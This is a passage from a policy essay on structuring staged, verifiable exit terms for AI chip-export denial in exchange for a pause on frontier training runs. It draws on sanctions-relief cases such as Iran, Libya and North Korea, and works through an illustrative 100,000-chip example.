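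Even a clear limit on training runs would have to fall as training methods improved, and the target might see each reduction as a new demand. The coalition could reduce this suspicion by including the rule for changes in the original terms. For example, the terms might let the limit fall by no more than two-thirds a year, the estimated pace at which methods improve. Each reduction would take effect only after a technical panel had confirmed the improvement, and it would apply to every member at once.

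The judge of whether the target has met the terms could be the coalition itself, a panel that includes the target's nominees, or a separate technical agency. The Iran deal used a technical agency, the IAEA, and the main sanctions relief followed its report. Nephew had expected Iran to need at least six months for its first nuclear steps, but Iran finished them in three. Knowing that the agency's report would bring relief probably encouraged Iran to hurry.

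The same agency was still confirming Iran's compliance in 2018, but its reports did not stop the United States from leaving the nuclear deal. A judge protects the target only if the coalition has to act on the judge's findings. The coalition could reverse the rule behind the UN snapback, which put the burden on whoever wanted relief to continue, and put the burden on whoever wants to stop it. Each lot of chips would go out after 60 days unless the judge had found that the target failed to take the step, so no government could delay relief just by withholding its agreement.

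Such a judge might still be unable to give a clear answer, because inspectors can't prove that no hidden chips exist. Exit terms that required certainty could keep a complying target waiting for years, as with South Africa's uranium. The terms would therefore have to state how much doubt is acceptable.

### The case for stages

A coalition could insist that the target meet all its obligations before receiving any relief. Nephew argued in 38 North that this would almost certainly doom talks with North Korea. The North Koreans, he wrote, would have little confidence in a promise that the United States had to keep only after a long delay, and little stake in the deal during its early months, when problems were most likely. Delays in keeping promises also damage later talks. In the 1990s an international consortium agreed to build two power reactors for North Korea in return for a nuclear freeze.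 When the North Koreans thought construction was slowing, the friction made other issues harder to negotiate.

*Sanctions Relaxation and Conflict Resolution* (Hudáková, Biersteker and Moret, 2021) makes the broadest comparison, covering 11 cases in which the United Nations, the European Union or the United States eased sanctions. It found that suspensions with time limits or conditions secured compliance better than open-ended ones. In Angola, the UN repeatedly suspended some of its sanctions for limited periods, and the peace process advanced. In Haiti, the UN suspended all its sanctions indefinitely to reward an agreement, but the parties did not carry it out, and the UN had to reimpose the sanctions and add more.

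All of the 11 cases except Haiti had some success, but the standard was generous. For example, getting members of the Taliban to negotiate counted as success, though the war continued. In five cases, including Iran, the gains were temporary or lasted only as long as both sides wanted them to. The finding about time limits is only suggestive because there were so few suspensions to compare.

Staged relief can also fail when the last stage requires too much. American and Venezuelan negotiators apparently agreed on which sanctions the United States would ease in return for specific changes to how Venezuela ran its 2024 election. Just Security reports that Venezuela did not make some of the changes, the United States restored the sanctions, and President Nicolás Maduro falsified the result to stay in power. An honest election might have removed him, and no schedule of sanctions relief could have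 compensated him for that.

### An example with 100,000 chips

In an illustrative example with invented values, a coalition offers a target 100,000 H100s in four lots of 25,000, one for each step that the judge verifies. The target values every 1,000 chips at one point, so each lot is worth 25 points. It loses 5, 10, 20 and 30 points by taking the four steps. The losses rise because the later steps take longer to undo, and the target can't recover them if the deal collapses.

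The third column gives the target's balance if the coalition withholds the lot due for that step. The balance is the value of the chips received so far minus the cost of the steps taken. The last two columns show the chips the target keeps if it quits after the lot arrives, and how long they would take to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the proposed ceiling.

| Verified step | Cost to the target | Balance if the coalition withholds the lot | Chips kept if the target quits after delivery | Days for a 10^27 FLOP run |
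|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declares its large clusters and lets inspectors check the list | 5 | −5 | 25,000 | 463 |
| Stops training above the ceiling | 10 | +10 | 50,000 | 231 |
| Moves all large clusters to monitored sites | 20 | +15 | 75,000 | 154 |
| Puts its chip factories under monitoring | 30 | +10 | 100,000 | 116 |

Each time the coalition reneges, the target loses one lot of chips that it has earned, worth 25 points. But it ends up worse off than when it started only if the coalition reneges at the first step, and then by 5 points. If the coalition promised all 100,000 chips in a single lot after the fourth step and then withheld them, the target would end up 65 points worse off.

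If the target quits after the first lot, it has 25,000 chips, which would take 15 months to complete the large run. The coalition has a checked list of the target's clusters and still holds 75,000 chips. If the coalition had delivered all 100,000 chips at the start, the target could complete the same run in under four months, and the coalition would have no list and no chips left to withhold.

With equal lots, the target loses 30 points by taking the fourth step and gains only 25, so a target that looked ahead would stop after the third lot with a balance of 40 instead of finishing with 35. Lots of 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 would fix this, since the target would gain more points from each lot than it lost by taking the step.

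The larger final lots also require more trust. If the target judges each step separately, it needs at least a 50% chance of delivery to take either of the first two, 67% for the third and 75% for the fourth. A single lot at the end would require 65% from the start. So a target that puts the chance at 60% would reject the single lot but take the first two steps of the staged deal. It would take the later steps too if prompt deliveries raised its confidence enough.

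Early deliveries may give the target less reason to trust the coalition than the coalition hopes, because a coalition that planned to withhold the largest one would still have good reason to make the small ones. The Obama administration kept the interim agreement with Iran for two years, which was fair evidence of how that administration would behave but little evidence of how the next one would.

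The example also stops at the last lot, when neither side has anything more to give but the target still has to refrain from training for years. So the coalition would need to keep supplying replacement chips, parts and software for as long as the pause lasted.

### Authority to deliver the relief

An American president who promised to release chips would need the legal power to do so. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly advises Congress to let presidents waive the sanctions it passes. He contrasts this with a law on Russian interference in the 2016 election. To waive that law's penalties for cyberattacks, a president would have needed evidence that Russia had tried to reduce the attacks, and Congress would have had at least 30 days to vote on any change. The tests for a waiver also differ between laws. Some refer to the "national interest" and others to "national security interests",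 and the Center on Global Energy Policy points out that nobody has settled who decides what these phrases require.

The United States and the other supplier governments would all have to issue licences. Each government could promise to consider licences later, or sign them in advance and make them take effect when the judge reports. In the Iran deal, the European Union and the United States signed their sanctions relief in advance, three months before it took effect. Signing licences in advance would let the target check them before it gave anything up. A parliament or a new minister could still cancel them, but would have to do so openly.

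Orders from the top can also arrive too late. Pauly recalls the German attack on Rotterdam in 1940, when the local commander threatened to bomb the city, then tried to call off the raid while he negotiated its surrender. His order reached the air base late, and the bombers dropped 60 tons of explosives. A slow licensing office would do less harm, but a target that had opened its data centres and was still waiting for chips might not care whether bad faith or a backlog caused the delay.

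### Making the relief usable and lasting

Iran's relief fell short after 2015 partly because of banking restrictions, but Nephew also blamed low oil prices and Iran's own bureaucracy. He projected that Iran would export 2 million barrels of oil a day in 2016, up from 1.5 million in 2012, but earn about $31 billion, down from $61 billion.

Nephew later advised in 38 North that promises should cover specific actions, not economic results such as a rate of growth. The United States would be responsible for removing sanctions, and North Korea for making use of the opportunity. Chips make this division easier in one way, because a coalition can promise a number of chips by a certain date. Its governments could even buy the chips beforehand and store them in a third country, so that a hesitant supplier could not delay delivery. But if the target's own regulators blocked the purchases, as China's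 have done with Nvidia's chips, the coalition should not be held responsible.

Small permissions can matter a great deal. For Iran, Nephew suggested licensing ordinary American business software, publishing clearer standards for checking customers, and letting American lawyers advise foreign companies on the rules. Equivalent permissions for chips would cover software drivers, security updates and repair visits.

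Someone in government also has to want the relief to work. Between 2009 and 2019, the US Treasury put twice as many people, companies, ships and aircraft on its sanctions lists as it took off. Pauly proposes a separate office to deliver relief and check whether trade has resumed. Nephew (2018), in *Libya*, adds that the United States should publish data on how relief is performing and be frank about its limits while it is still negotiating. He admits this could make an agreement harder to reach.

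Sanctions relief can work quickly when companies want the business, as it did in Libya. The United States lifted its travel ban in February 2004 and ended most other sanctions that September. In January 2005 Libya awarded 15 oil exploration agreements, 11 of them to American companies. Foreign investment tripled in 2005 and doubled in 2006. High oil prices helped, as Nephew acknowledges, and fewer American politicians opposed the Libya deal than opposed the Iran deal. AI companies would probably be as keen to sell chips to China as oil companies were to drill in Libya, so political risk may be the larger obstacle.

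Requiring notice before a licence is revoked would reduce that risk. Iran's 2026 oil licence had no such requirement. Just Security observes that companies are more likely to rely on a broad, long-lasting licence, especially when officials encourage them to use it, as they recently have for Venezuela.

A long notice period could give a cheating state time to stockpile chips. To reduce this risk, the coalition could end sales at once if the judge found a serious breach of the pause. A member that wanted to end sales for any other reason, such as a clash at sea, would have to give a year's notice and keep servicing the chips it had already sold. But a government facing an emergency such as a war would probably ignore the notice period, even if it had agreed to it.

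### Penalties on both sides

If the coalition reneges, the target can resume training, but doing so would give its opponents grounds to punish it further, as Iran did after 2018. Some groups still return to their old conduct when relief fails to arrive. Pauly cites research by Andrew Miller that found armed groups attacked fewer civilians after the International Criminal Court indicted people linked to them. When the court did not lift the indictments, attacks returned to their earlier level.

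A deposit would be a milder remedy. At 2025 prices, one lot of 25,000 H100s costs about $780 million. Coalition members could place that sum with a neutral bank before each step, and the bank would pay it to the target if the judge found that the members had withheld the chips without cause. The payment would compensate a small country reasonably well, but it would do little to restrain an American president who thought the balance of power was at stake. The US government could also threaten the bank with sanctions, as it threatened European companies that traded with Iran.

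Snapback protects the coalition, but for chips it can stop only new supplies and servicing. It may also be slower than it looks. Nephew warned in 38 North that sanctions on North Korea depend mainly on foreign companies and governments, which the United States had spent years persuading. A chip coalition would have fewer to persuade, since a few governments and fewer than a dozen companies control most of the supply. But a Dutch or Korean company that had rebuilt its business in China would lobby against losing it again, so members should agree beforehand that a finding by the judge suspends deliveries automatically.

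The response should also be proportionate to the breach. When Iran first exceeded its heavy-water limit, in early 2016, the excess was less than 1% and Iran corrected it within a week. Nephew considered this a predictable result of running a continuous production line and expected it to happen again. Data centres will have similar lapses, such as a training run that goes slightly over its limit or a shipment that someone registers late. If every lapse could end the deal, members who disliked it would look for lapses. Delaying the next lot until the target corrects the mistake would be enough.

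### The coalition's own pause

If the coalition's companies kept training, the target would lose more and more by complying, and no fixed quantity of chips would make up for the loss for long. The coalition's own pause also gives the target evidence about what the coalition wants.

Pauly draws on the political scientist Kenneth Oye, who studied bargaining over trade. Some threats create a link between two issues, which the coercer can keep or drop as it likes. Others rely on a link that already exists, and these are easier to trust because the reason for the punishment disappears when the target complies. For example, in 1890 an American tariff on Hawaiian sugar caused a depression in Hawaii, and many planters came to favour joining the United States. The tariff would then no longer apply, because their sugar would not be foreign.

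A coalition that wants only a pause has no reason to keep denying chips once inspectors can confirm that the target has stopped training, but a coalition that is also racing does. A coalition can best show that it isn't racing by pausing its own training.

The argument for requiring the coalition to accept the same limits as the target rests more on reasoning than on cases, since none of the sanctions studied here bound the coercers in this way. The term could fail because the coalition would keep its existing models and its larger stock of chips, so it could resume from a stronger position, and because the target would worry about secret training in American data centres. Inspection rights would let the target check for secret training. An American government that refused them would have trouble persuading China to admit inspectors.

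### End dates and reviews

Chip denial and the pause need separate terms for ending. Scher and colleagues would end the pause when conditions are no longer catastrophically dangerous. Their suggested conditions include a field of AI safety research with years of success and an established consensus that its methods work. A target of chip denial can't predict when researchers will reach that consensus, so it shouldn't have to wait until then to get chips.

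The coalition could tie the end of chip denial to a fixed date, a condition or a regular review. The Center on Global Energy Policy suggests that Congress review each set of emergency sanctions every four years. The sanctions would end unless both chambers voted within 90 days to continue them. The president could not then restart them for at least a year without a new emergency and an immediate vote. *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (Kilcrease 2026), which draws on 20 cases of American economic pressure, proposes annual reviews. It also proposes that officials decide in advance what would count as failure, so that a policy that isn't working doesn't continue by default.

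These ideas have little statistical support. Hedman's thesis found no clear benefit from expiry dates and possible harm from reviews. A target may wait for the expiry date, and each review gives opponents of a deal another chance to attack it. The UN snapback's expiry date pushed European governments to use it in 2025. A better rule might let restrictions lapse only for states that the judge has found to be complying, with no expiry date for the rest. The target would then gain nothing by waiting, and the coalition's members would have to vote openly to keep punishing a state that had complied.

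### Does relief throw away leverage?

Critics of sanctions relief argue that the coercer gives up its leverage too soon. Nephew (2018) replies in *The Hard Part* that sanctions get their power from the ability to turn the pain on and off, so a target that comes to see them as permanent has less reason to change its conduct. The recent record with Iran does not settle the argument, since neither "maximum pressure" nor the later attempt to return to the 2015 deal succeeded, as Nephew notes elsewhere.

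Hudáková and colleagues go further and argue that relief need not reduce leverage, because the coercer can reimpose sanctions. But relief does reduce leverage when it consists of chips, because each delivered lot gives the target more to use and leaves the coalition with less to withhold. The coalition should aim to get a step of comparable value from the target for each lot, and to keep the target dependent on later supplies.

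Sanctioning countries can also lose leverage through evasion. Nephew complained in 38 North that Chinese and Russian sanctions-busting gave North Korea some of the benefits of relief without any concessions, and he wanted penalties for it even at the risk of damaging the talks. Smuggled chips likewise give the target of chip denial some of what it would otherwise have to make concessions to get.

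### Can an American promise outlast an election?

No term can bind a future president completely, but a coalition can design the deal so that the target relies less on a president's promise. In the example with equal lots, if the United States withdrew after the third delivery, the target would have received chips worth 75 points for steps that set it back 35 points. It would lose future deliveries but would still have gained from joining. The steps that are hardest to undo should therefore come late, and the chips for each step should arrive before the next election if possible.

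The United States lifted its sanctions on Libya in stages, which protected the relief from a scandal. After most of the sanctions had ended, reports emerged that Libya's government had plotted to murder the Saudi crown prince. In response, the United States kept Libya on its list of state sponsors of terrorism until 2006, but it did not restore the sanctions it had already lifted. George W. Bush was president throughout, so the case shows only that staged relief can survive a crisis under the leader who granted it.

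Granting relief in stages works less well for the later steps. Moving data centres or limiting chip factories burdens a state for many years, and a state that has let its chip industry shrink can't rebuild it in a few months. China would have to trust several American presidents in turn, or keep enough of its own chip industry that it didn't need to. The coalition might have to accept monitored Chinese factories, even though they would reduce its leverage, because China would be unlikely to join without them.

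### When no terms are enough

Exit terms can make a promise more believable, but they can't make the forbidden work less valuable to the target. If the target would lose 110 points by taking the four steps, no way of dividing 100,000 chips would persuade it, even if it were certain of getting them. The coalition could offer more chips, but that would give the target more of what it needs to train. A government that thinks advanced AI will decide the next war, or its own survival, may expect to lose more by stopping than a coalition could safely offer.

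Terms will also fail if the target believes the coalition wants to keep it permanently inferior. A Chinese official who believed this would see inspections as spying, slower chips as a way of holding China back, and the later lots as promises the coalition would find an excuse to break. The official would have some evidence, since Kilcrease's definition of economic pressure includes measures that limit another country's capabilities with no expectation that its behaviour will change, and many American supporters of chip controls want them to do that.

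Better drafting of exit terms can't help when the target rightly believes that complying won't bring relief. Pauly advises governments to be honest with themselves about whether they would accept compliance. He criticises the American ultimatum to the Taliban in 2001, which President Bush later said would help justify a strike by exposing their defiance. If the members of a chip coalition would keep denying China the best chips even after it joined a pause, they should not present denial as a bargain, because a false offer would lose them the trust they might need for a later one.

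A coalition in that position can still block what it can and look for smaller agreements that both sides want. Pauly recommends something similar for North Korea, where he thinks the United States should set aside disarmament for now and work on arms control and reducing the risk of war. With China, smaller agreements could build on the 2024 one about AI and nuclear weapons, which doesn't depend on chips.
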